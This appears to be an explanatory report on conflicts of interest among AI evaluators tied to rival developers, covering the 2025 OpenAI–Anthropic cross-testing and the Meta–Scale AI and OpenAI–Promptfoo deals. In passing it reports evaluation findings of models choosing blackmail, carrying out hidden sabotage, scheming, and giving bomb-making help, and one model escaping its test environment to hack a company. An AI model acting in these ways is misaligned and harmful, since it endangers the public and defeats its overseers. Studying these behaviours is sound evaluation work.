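# Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators tied to rival developers or states

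## How a tie to a rival can distort or misuse an AI evaluation

Developers of advanced AI systems let outsiders test those systems for danger before and after release. A third-party evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that does this testing or reviews the developer's safety practices. The term includes auditors, as well as red-teamers, who attack a system to find out how it fails. Some evaluators have an owner, funder, staff member or home government with a stake in a competitor of the developer under test. Such a tie can lead to a biased finding, which is harsher or milder than the evidence supports. It can also lead to leakage, in which the developer's confidential information passes to the competitor, either on purpose or through what people remember.

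### What evaluators do and what they see

Most evaluations give a model questions or tasks and judge what it does. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists the usual aims: to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or automate a cyberattack, whether it deceives or sabotages, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and how much it would help a malicious person in practice. Evaluators may design these tests themselves. They may also rerun the developer's tests and check the developer's reasoning, or lend expertise that the developer lacks. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes these functions in detail.

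Evaluators' access varies widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same public access as any user. A few get an unreleased model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades model access by depth. With black-box access the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access the evaluator can inspect the model's inner workings in full and retrain it. Access can also extend to the company's incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and staff, whom an evaluator may want to interview. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer for weeks or months, can see much of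 this. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anthropic announced the first such partnership in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators were to have employee-like access.

Developers have reasons to allow outside evaluation. In-house teams share assumptions and work to release deadlines, and Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and developers then fixed. A credible outside report also helps to win over cautious customers and insurers. Much of the evidence about these systems is secret, so the public needs someone outside the company to examine it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent of Americans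 favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if that meant slower development.

Deeper access makes an evaluation more accurate. An evaluator who can switch off a model's refusals can tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it, and so misses fewer dangers. An evaluator with more time and context can rerun a suspicious test, and so raises fewer false alarms. A developer that fears leaks therefore cannot shut the evaluator out of everything sensitive without making the evaluation worse.

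### Why bias and leakage need different remedies

An evaluator can bias a finding without falsifying anything. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes the choices involved in even a routine automated test. The evaluator picks the benchmark, words the prompts, decides how hard to work at drawing out the model's best performance (called elicitation) and writes the marking scheme. An evaluator who wants a harsh result can rewrite the prompts through fifty rounds until the model does something alarming, then lead the report with that run. One who wants a mild result can stop at the model's first refusal. Both evaluators have made defensible choices, and they may not realize they are biased. The guidance recommends that evaluators who refine a protocol through repeated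 changes record each change and the reason for it, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

Information can also leak without any bad motive. Hurel and colleagues name competitors and states among the likely thieves, but they distinguish deliberate theft from accidental exposure. In their example of an accident, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023 with too little protection, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Knowledge of how a company trains its models may be as valuable as the files, since a competitor with enough of it could build something similar. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who serve several AI companies could inadvertently carry such tacit knowledge from one to another. This concern applies directly to METR, a nonprofit evaluator that works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some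 of this transfer is desirable, however. Brundage and colleagues count the spread of good safety practice between companies as a benefit of shared auditors, but they also list "information spillovers" as a concern in a footnote of the same paper.

Leaks and bias are separate risks, so preventing one may not prevent the other. Suppose an evaluator with no stake in any developer works inside one company in March and its competitor in June, and reports fairly on both. In June she still knows which approaches the first company tried and abandoned, and her questions may reveal this even if she never mentions it. Another evaluator, who owns shares in a competitor of the developer being evaluated, may write a slanted report even if working in a locked room on a laptop the developer monitors keeps any secrets from getting out.

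A developer limits leakage by controlling what evaluators see, what they take away and where they work next. Limiting bias depends on who makes the judgement and whether anyone else can check it. These aims can conflict, because some measures that protect the developer's secrets also remove evidence an outsider could use to catch a slanted finding. Examples are non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which limit what an evaluator may reveal, and redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication at the developer's request. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A system that guarded against leakage but paid little attention to bias would fit that description.

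### The kinds of tie

The most obvious tie is ownership, where a competitor holds shares in the evaluator or buys it outright, or the evaluator's staff hold shares in the competitor. Funding is a looser tie and includes grants, free computing power and gifts from charities whose donors have money in AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critic's account, describes ties of this sort, and a revolving door of personnel, across the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. An evaluator has a business tie when it sells something else to a developer. Accenture, for instance, also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products.

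Staff ties include past, current and hoped-for jobs, as well as friendships and marriages. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Evaluators can also have ties to their home government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, has a mandate that includes looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. That is a reasonable aim for a state, but hardly a neutral starting point for an evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

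Several of these are ties to the company under test, but the same tie becomes a tie to a rival when the evaluator tests a competitor. Accenture's sales agreement with Anthropic, its business partner, would be a tie to a rival if Accenture evaluated OpenAI. Such conflicts are bound to come up often. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, as Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR, and most people with the right expertise have already had contact with the companies.

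### Two opposite pulls

A common worry is that evaluators go easy on whoever pays them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many are small enough to depend directly on the companies they assess. A fixed fee doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient, because the evaluator still wants to be hired again. Working for free doesn't remove it either. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that its need for access gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

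Unlike a paying client, a rival can benefit from a damning report, which may delay a competitor's release or send its customers elsewhere. Rules written with the paying client in mind can miss this altogether. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, requires that the developer under test have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. As Bak-Coleman (2026) observes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, control by a competitor would not breach that condition, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held.

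### How much a biased result is still worth: an invented example

A finding from a tester tied to a rival is still evidence, but the tie changes how much it should shift a reader's beliefs. In a made-up example, suppose that one in five new models has a serious flaw, and that a neutral tester reports a flaw in 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. A tester tied to a rival looks harder and is quicker to allege a flaw, so it reports one in 95% of flawed models and 40% of sound ones. A tester that depends on the developer's money reports one in 50% of flawed models and only 2% of sound ones.

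Out of 1,000 models, 200 have the flaw. The neutral tester flags 160 of those and 80 of the 800 sound models, so 160 of its 240 alarms (67%) are correct. The rival's tester flags 190 flawed models and 320 sound ones, so 190 of its 510 alarms (37%) are correct. Its clean results are more reliable, however, because only 10 of the 490 models it passes are flawed (2%), compared with 40 of the 760 that the neutral tester passes (5%).

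| Invented tester | Alarm if flawed | Alarm if sound | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Tied to a rival | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| Paid by the developer | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

The ratio between the first two columns measures how strongly an alarm indicates a real flaw. An alarm from the neutral tester is eight times as likely when the flaw exists as when it doesn't, but an alarm from the rival's tester is only about 2.4 times as likely. A clean result is stronger evidence from the rival's tester than from the neutral one, because the rival's tester was looking for something to criticize and found nothing. A rival's praise therefore carries more weight than its criticism, while the opposite is true of the paid tester.

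The rule about praise holds only if the rival tested thoroughly. If the rival's tester had poor access and caught only half of the real flaws, but still had a 40% false-alarm rate, a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to just 17%. Short tests are common. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, while AEF-1 treats twenty as often necessary.

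Rivals may also want each other to look safe. A bad accident can set back a whole industry, and companies that test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, may have a reason to be lenient because their own models will be tested in turn. A state that finds an exploitable weakness in a foreign model may prefer to keep it secret and use it. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the direction of bias isn't obvious, because a rival that wants a competitor's model to look weak will report that it can do little, which also makes the model look safer.

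A rival's criticism can also deserve more credence than the example gives it. The 37% applies to a verdict given without evidence. If the tester publishes the prompts and others can reproduce the failure, it hardly matters who found it.

### Independence and five safeguards

These calculations assume that readers know about the tie. A reader who thinks the rival's tester is neutral will put the chance of a flaw at 67% when it should be 37%. A reader who wrongly suspects a neutral tester will put the chance too low and dismiss a warning that deserved attention. This is why it helps to separate, as financial auditors have long done, independence in fact, which means judging without influence, from independence in appearance, which means that a reasonable, informed outsider would see the judgment as free of influence. An evaluator can have either one without the other. Brundage and colleagues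 suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes to help with both.

The strictest safeguard is to exclude evaluators who have a given tie. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would exclude organisations that frontier AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. Because it refers to "companies" in the plural, the rule can cover ties to rivals as well as to the company under test. Exclusion guards against both bias and leakage, but it also shrinks an already small pool of evaluators. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and would have everyone else declare theirs.

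Recusal is narrower because it keeps a person with a conflict out of only the work or decision that the conflict affects. Bak-Coleman offers a model from medicine that explicitly covers competitors. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, a panellist with a relevant tie to the maker of a competing drug or device may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. This rule protects the verdict, but it would not protect a developer's secrets, because the panellist still hears the discussion.

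Disclosure tells readers about the tie but doesn't remove it. In the invented example, it lowers their estimate from 67% to the correct 37%, but it can't recover the information a neutral test would have supplied. It may prevent leakage if it comes early enough for the developer to refuse access. It is unclear how far back disclosure must reach. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months, whereas the AEF-1 employment question that Bak-Coleman quotes covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation.

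An information barrier is a set of rules and technical limits that keeps one client's information from staff who serve another. Companies negotiating mergers already use "clean teams", people who may read the other side's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. For AI evaluations, Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire, access only to what each person's task requires, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. These measures don't address bias. Information barriers also require enough staff for separate teams, so an evaluator with only one biosecurity specialist can't set one up for biosecurity work.

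A cooling-off period is a set time someone must wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it evaluates, or that company's rival. It reduces both harms, because secrets become outdated and a job two years away is less tempting than one that starts next month. But long periods are hard to impose where there are so few experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could instead join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, which limits their influence on the verdict but still lets them see part of a competitor's system.

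## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing models, so each was evaluating a rival when they tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic's results are in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI's are in a parallel post (OpenAI, 2025).

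### What each company tested

Anthropic tested two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on public sale, and each company ran its own models through the same tests for comparison. The testers used the API, the interface through which customers' software sends prompts to a model, so the results describe the models rather than ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add instructions and filters.

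Each company relaxed some of its models' external safety filters, which would have blocked the test prompts. Otherwise, the testers had little access beyond what a paying customer gets. OpenAI read and quoted Claude's written reasoning, while Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it didn't work with Anthropic's testing tools.

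Each company chose its own tests. In the one that took Anthropic the most work, a version of Claude that rarely refuses requests played the user in thousands of invented situations, and another copy of Claude scored the replies. Anthropic was looking for whistleblowing, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and cooperation with harmful requests. Other tests gave models a chance to blackmail someone in a fictional company, or to carry out a harmful side task without a second AI noticing.

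OpenAI tested whether models follow a developer's instructions when a user pushes against them, make up facts, and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. It also tested for scheming in 13 simulated tasks, which it had designed with the outside evaluator Apollo Research and ran 100 times each. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then faces a situation where using it would help.

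| Test | Tester | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a hidden password secret | OpenAI | Both had perfect scores | o3 had a perfect score |
| Resisting common jailbreaks | OpenAI | Strong, with slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini | o3 and o4-mini strong, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 weaker |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Refused as many as 70%, gave few false answers | o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer, gave more false answers |
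| Scheming | OpenAI | Sonnet 4 did well, Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly | o3 did well, o4-mini did poorly |
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | Opus 4 sometimes, Sonnet 4 rarely | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often, o3 about as cautious as Sonnet 4 |
| Wrongly refusing requests | Anthropic | Sonnet 4 in under 1% of conversations | o3 in about 4% |
| Hidden sabotage | Anthropic | Succeeded more often | Succeeded less often |

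Anthropic's harshest finding was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with improvised bombs and with planning attacks on sporting events when the system prompt encouraged it, often after a single direct request. In the blackmail test, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had altered the scenario for those two models, so the figures aren't comparable with Claude's. Bowman and colleagues found that none of the models from either company were egregiously misaligned.

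### Signs of bias

Neither company used the results to claim it was safer than the other. Anthropic said it wanted broad impressions more than precise comparisons, and OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions. Anthropic also judged OpenAI's o3 to be as well aligned as its own models or better, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models did best at following a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. Praise from a rival is strong evidence if the rival tested properly, for the reasons given in the previous section.

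OpenAI also corrected an error that had favoured its own models. Its automatic grader had marked many of Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. After checking by hand, OpenAI concluded that these grading errors explained most of the gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on common jailbreaks. In another test, the model plays a maths tutor who mustn't give away the answer. OpenAI's models can take instructions through an extra channel that Claude lacks, and using that channel lifted o3's score above 0.98, but OpenAI based the main comparison on results without it.

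If anything, the choice of tests probably helped the rival, because a test aimed at one company's weaknesses can easily miss the other's. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming tasks by looking for situations that tripped up its own smaller reasoning models, and the questions in one of its factual tests were meant to be hard for ChatGPT. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults.

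Anthropic, by contrast, ran OpenAI's models in a text-only set-up that it had optimized for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6% of all transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues thought their set-up was almost certainly the cause. They thought this made the more complex tests hard to interpret but didn't substantially change the findings on misuse and sycophancy. Claude also graded the answers, which is another possible source of bias. It didn't see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where a model named itself, but it could still have favoured answers written in a style like its own. Anthropic could easily have checked for this by adding a second grader from another company.

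Self-interest is easier to find in the wording. OpenAI presents Claude's refusals in its summary mainly as a loss of usefulness. It qualifies the false answers of o3 and o4-mini by adding that the test was difficult and allowed no web access, although Claude had worked under the same restriction. Anthropic mentions the misuse problems of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in its opening summary but leaves out Claude's greater success at sabotage, which it attributes in the body of the report mostly to the poor tool set-up. Both companies also point to newer models of their own, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as improvements, although the rival company had not tested them.

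The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. This let each company catch technical mistakes, but also let it ask for gentler wording, and outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the earlier drafts. The published results show little sign of an unfair attack, but outsiders can't rule out leniency because no neutral tester has run the same tests for comparison. Anthropic published some of its test materials, including the sabotage and blackmail tests, so others can rerun those.

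### Reciprocity as a repeated game

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing each other, which gave both companies a reason to be fair and a reason to be lenient. A hypothetical game separates these incentives. Two companies test each other, and each can write a harsh report that exaggerates faults, a fair report, or a lenient report that omits faults.

A company that writes a harsh report gains 2 points by winning customers, and the company it tested loses 4. With a fair report, the writer gains nothing and the tested company loses 1 point because the report reveals real faults. With a lenient report, the writer loses 1 point because the report helps a competitor, and the tested company gains 2. The table is illustrative and shows one company's total for a single round.

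| This company's report | Rival writes a harsh report | Rival writes a fair report | Rival writes a lenient report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Fair | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| Lenient | −5 | −2 | 1 |

If there is only one round, each company does better with a harsh report whatever its rival does, so both write one and each loses 2 points. If they may meet again, each can threaten to answer one harsh report with harsh reports in every later round. Suppose each round has a two-in-three chance of being followed by another, which makes three rounds on average. If both companies always write fair reports, each loses an average of 3 points. A company that starts with a harsh report instead gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 in each later round, of which there are two on average, so it also loses 3. If the chance of another round is higher than two in three, a company loses more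 by starting with a harsh report than by staying fair.

The same threat also sustains leniency, which leaves both companies better off. Two lenient companies gain 1 point each per round, while two fair ones lose 1 each. With these numbers, leniency is also easier to sustain than fairness. It holds once the chance of another round exceeds one in two, because a company that breaks the arrangement has more to lose. The table leaves out the harm that hidden faults do to the public. Outsiders can change the balance by rerunning the tests and exposing lenient reports. Once exposure takes more than 2 points a round on average from a lenient company, both companies do better by being fair.

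The threat of later retaliation was probably weak, because the 2025 exercise was a pilot and Bowman and colleagues expected such joint work to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. It takes a lot of organizing and often requires expertise in unfamiliar models. But exchanging results early made retaliation possible within a single round, since each company could see what the other was about to publish while it could still change its own report. Anthropic's detailed examples of GPT-4.1 helping to plan violence are hard to reconcile with an agreement to be lenient, although milder leniency would be difficult to detect.

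### Contract terms and the loss of access

After the tests but before the reports were published, the two companies disagreed over OpenAI's other uses of Claude. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic announced on 1 August that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API after discovering that OpenAI engineers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, in work on GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* cites WIRED's reporting that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

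An Anthropic spokesperson called this a direct violation of the company's terms, The American Bazaar reported, while OpenAI described its use of Claude as "industry standard" and the cut-off as disappointing. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". That promise is hard to apply because a company could send Claude the same prompts about self-harm, and compare the answers with its own model's, either to check Claude's safety or to improve its own product.

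Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms, reproduces a fuller text that also bans reverse engineering and helping anyone else do these things. That text makes an exception for what Anthropic has "expressly approved", but it is unclear whether the exception covers the whole ban or only the resale of its services.

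These terms don't forbid a rival to evaluate Claude, but they can restrict how it uses what it learns. Bowman and colleagues say that testing OpenAI's models helped Anthropic improve its own testing tools, a benefit that both companies presumably welcomed. However, a rival that trained a new model on Claude's answers from a test could breach the terms. This is distillation, in which a developer uses a stronger model's outputs to train a cheaper one that approximates it, and it is the main way secrets could leak from an exercise confined to public models. An independent evaluator could also breach the ban on helping others by passing Claude's answers to a competitor that wants to train on them.

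Such a ban protects against leakage but can add to bias. A rival that needs the developer's approval to run tests has a reason to keep its report polite. The developer can also enforce its terms when that suits its business and overlook breaches when it doesn't. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) alleges this kind of selective enforcement in the case of Cursor, a coding tool that had been bought by SpaceX, the owner of the rival developer xAI. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it meant to stop supplying Cursor with its models and proposed 12 November as the end date. In State of AI's view, Anthropic had broader grounds under its own terms to do the same, but it was expanding its dealings with Cursor while buying computing power from SpaceX. Cursor isn't a safety evaluator, but a rival testing a developer's models would depend on the same discretion.

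### Attempts at a second exchange

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models again under a joint agreement. The day the reports came out, TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* reported a call for more such testing. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* described talks on a new agreement.

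Reports disagree on how far the talks got. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described them as ongoing. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* said it was unclear whether the companies had finalized the agreement before a series of security incidents at OpenAI, including one in which a model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons, but took this from a podcast's summary of the reporting. The companies probably came close to a deal, but nobody outside them has shown that they signed one.

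The proposed terms were stricter about leakage than anything the companies described in 2025. A legally binding agreement would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and barred both from keeping the other's data. Excluding unreleased models keeps a rival away from the most valuable secrets, but it also means the tester can warn of a problem only after the public has the model. A ban on keeping data would make distillation harder, but depending on what counts as data, it could also leave the tester without the transcripts it needs to defend a disputed finding.

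Ehsan suggests that company lawyers might resist even these terms because, if a developer releases a model after a rival has warned in writing that it is dangerous, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. The first company to agree to such testing takes on this risk while competitors that stay out avoid it, so Ehsan expects cross-testing to last only if a rule requires everyone to take part. He also worries that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other (the lenient outcome of the game above), which would do little for safety and make it harder for smaller companies to compete.

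Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, proposed a wider version in September 2026, in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would run their safety tests on one another's models (Swissinfo, *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*). An agreement to be lenient would be harder to maintain among eight or nine companies, because one fair report could expose all the lenient ones. But with seven or eight rivals testing each model, a company that criticized a competitor unfairly could hide more easily among the other critics.

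Developers can also test a competitor's public models without being tested in return. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme, working with researchers from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles, and compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Testers in work like this are not restrained by the threat of a matching report, so readers depend more on being able to check their methods.

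The companies have since put more of their joint effort into other arrangements. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported, and none of them is a rival developer.

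## Scale AI and Promptfoo: evaluators acquired by a developer

A developer may acquire an evaluator that was previously independent. In June 2025, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, which was then working for most of the leading AI developers, Meta's competitors. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes software that companies use to test models from many developers, including OpenAI's competitors.

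### Scale's roles before the deal

Scale's main business was training data. It hired people, including historians and scientists with doctorates, to label material and write examples that developers used to improve their models. A single annotation could cost as much as $100, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). In a press release, Scale AI (2024) listed Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic among the organizations that trusted it. Google was the largest customer. Reuters' sources said it spent about $150 million on Scale's services in 2024, when Scale's revenue was $870 million.

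Scale also ranked its customers' models. In May 2024, it launched its SEAL Leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) called the company a "third-party model evaluator trusted by leading AI labs". Scale kept the test questions private so that developers couldn't train on them.

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf, FedScoop reported. Scale said the two would design tests together, which might cover maths, reasoning and coding. Developers could volunteer a model for testing before release and then decide whether to share the results with governments. It is unclear how many did so in the four months before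 Meta's deal.

Scale's roles conflicted even before Meta invested. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 critique, argues that a company that sells training data will tend to favour models trained on that data, even if it acts in good faith. The researchers tested this using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for the staff of two data companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two new models' replies to 805 new questions. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that model 49% of the time. Human experts may be more or less partial, but the experiment shows how a ranking can favour a client without anyone intending it.

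### Meta's stake and Scale's promises

Scale announced its deal with Meta on 12 June 2025. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), gave the price as $14.35 billion, which valued Scale at over $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Meta received a 49% non-voting stake. In its accounts for that quarter, Meta wrote that it did not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations.

Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to run Meta's new superintelligence lab. He took roughly ten employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). ARY News' *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO* reported that Meta didn't plan to take a seat on Scale's board, but Wang kept his, so a senior Meta executive was a director of Scale. According to the headline of Newcomer's *Wang Sells But Keeps Control of Scale AI*, he also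 kept control of the company. If he did, Meta's own lack of votes was a weaker protection against Meta's influence than it sounded.

Six days after the announcement, Scale promised in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) that Meta would have no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. Scale would keep each customer's data separate, and outside security firms would continue testing its systems. Wang would have no part in daily management or customer work and would remain bound by confidentiality. Scale's conflict rules included recusal where a director might see competitively sensitive information.

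These measures, an information barrier and a recusal rule, mainly limit what Wang and Meta could learn from then on and do much less about what Wang already knew. A chief executive can find out what each customer is ordering, and an order for training data shows where a developer thinks its models are weak and what it plans to build next. Wang could keep every document secret and still use that knowledge when choosing research priorities at Meta.

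### What the customers did

Scale argued that separate management and data controls were enough. Its chief financial officer, Dennis Cinelli, said in CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) that the company was "not captive to Meta" and still in business with all its customers. The argument has some merit, since only about ten of some 1,500 employees had moved to Meta, and a proven leak would have damaged a company in which Meta had just invested billions. The news reports about departing customers describe a fear of leaks but don't identify an actual leak.

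Google wasn't reassured. Before the deal, it had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025. Five sources told Reuters that it now planned to cut ties, and that same week it was talking to Scale's competitors about taking over the work. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. The sources said customers worried that Meta could learn their research priorities and technical plans, because they often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on. Google had been looking for other suppliers for more than a year, but the sources said Meta's deal led it to start trying to end all its key contracts with Scale.

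OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence. Just after the deal, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI would keep working with Scale (Fortune, 2025). Within a week, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out. But according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), a spokesperson said the phase-out had begun before Meta invested, because OpenAI needed more specialized data than Scale could provide.

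Scale's later results don't settle the matter. Forbes reported that revenue rose to just under $1 billion in 2025, but Meta had agreed to increase its spending with Scale dramatically, according to Platformer, and Scale was shifting towards building AI applications for large companies and governments. Cinelli also said that the data business had grown every month since the deal, which could be true even if the growth started from a much lower base. By November 2025, Scale's website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers. In 2026, the company cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI developers, which it described as an adjustment to clients' changing needs (Livemint, *Scale AI layoffs*).

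The safeguards may have worked, but they didn't persuade the customer with the most to lose. A source told Platformer that Scale had expected Meta's rivals to leave. That weakens the argument that fear of losing the rivals' business would keep Scale and Meta honest, since Scale seems to have accepted that loss when it made the deal.

### The rankings and the government work

Scale continued to rank models after Meta became its largest outside investor. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, promised in an open letter the week after the deal that Scale would stay "model-agnostic" and keep producing "unbiased leaderboards". In September 2025 Scale added a ranking called SEAL Showdown, which, according to OODA Loop, relies on votes from unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries.

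Scale could keep that promise in good faith and still publish a biased ranking. If Meta bought more training data from Scale while Google bought less, the bias that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* found would increasingly help Meta's models. A developer that obtained Scale's private questions could also train its model to answer them. Outsiders can't inspect those questions, but SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks on Scale AI's *SEAL LLM Leaderboards*, also has a public version that anyone can rerun. If Meta's models did unusually well on only the private version, that would be a reason for suspicion, though not proof.

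Scale's government business grew. The Pentagon awarded it two contracts worth about $100 million each in August and September 2025. The second became a $500 million agreement in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). That agreement is for sifting data and supporting decisions, not evaluating models. Scale AI (2025) also announced an evaluation partnership with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025.

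It is less clear what happened to the original American agreement. CIO Dive reported in 2026 that CAISI now tests models under direct agreements with developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements don't need Scale as an intermediary, but neither CAISI nor Scale appears to have announced that their own agreement ended, or that Meta's stake had anything to do with the change.

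The contrast between Google and the government customers makes sense if leaks were the main concern. Google had secrets that Meta could use, while the Pentagon doesn't compete with Meta and so had less to fear from a leak. A government that relies on Scale's evaluations should worry more about bias, but bias is harder to notice than a competitor's ownership stake and gives any single customer less reason to leave.

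### Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March 2026 that it would acquire Promptfoo, a 23-employee company founded in 2024. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). The deal still had to meet the usual closing conditions, but the project page has since described Promptfoo as "now part of OpenAI".

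Promptfoo makes red-teaming software that runs simulated attacks on a customer's AI application to check, for instance, whether it leaks data or misuses its tools. More than 350,000 developers had used the software by the time of the announcement, as had teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating AI agents that work alongside a company's staff.

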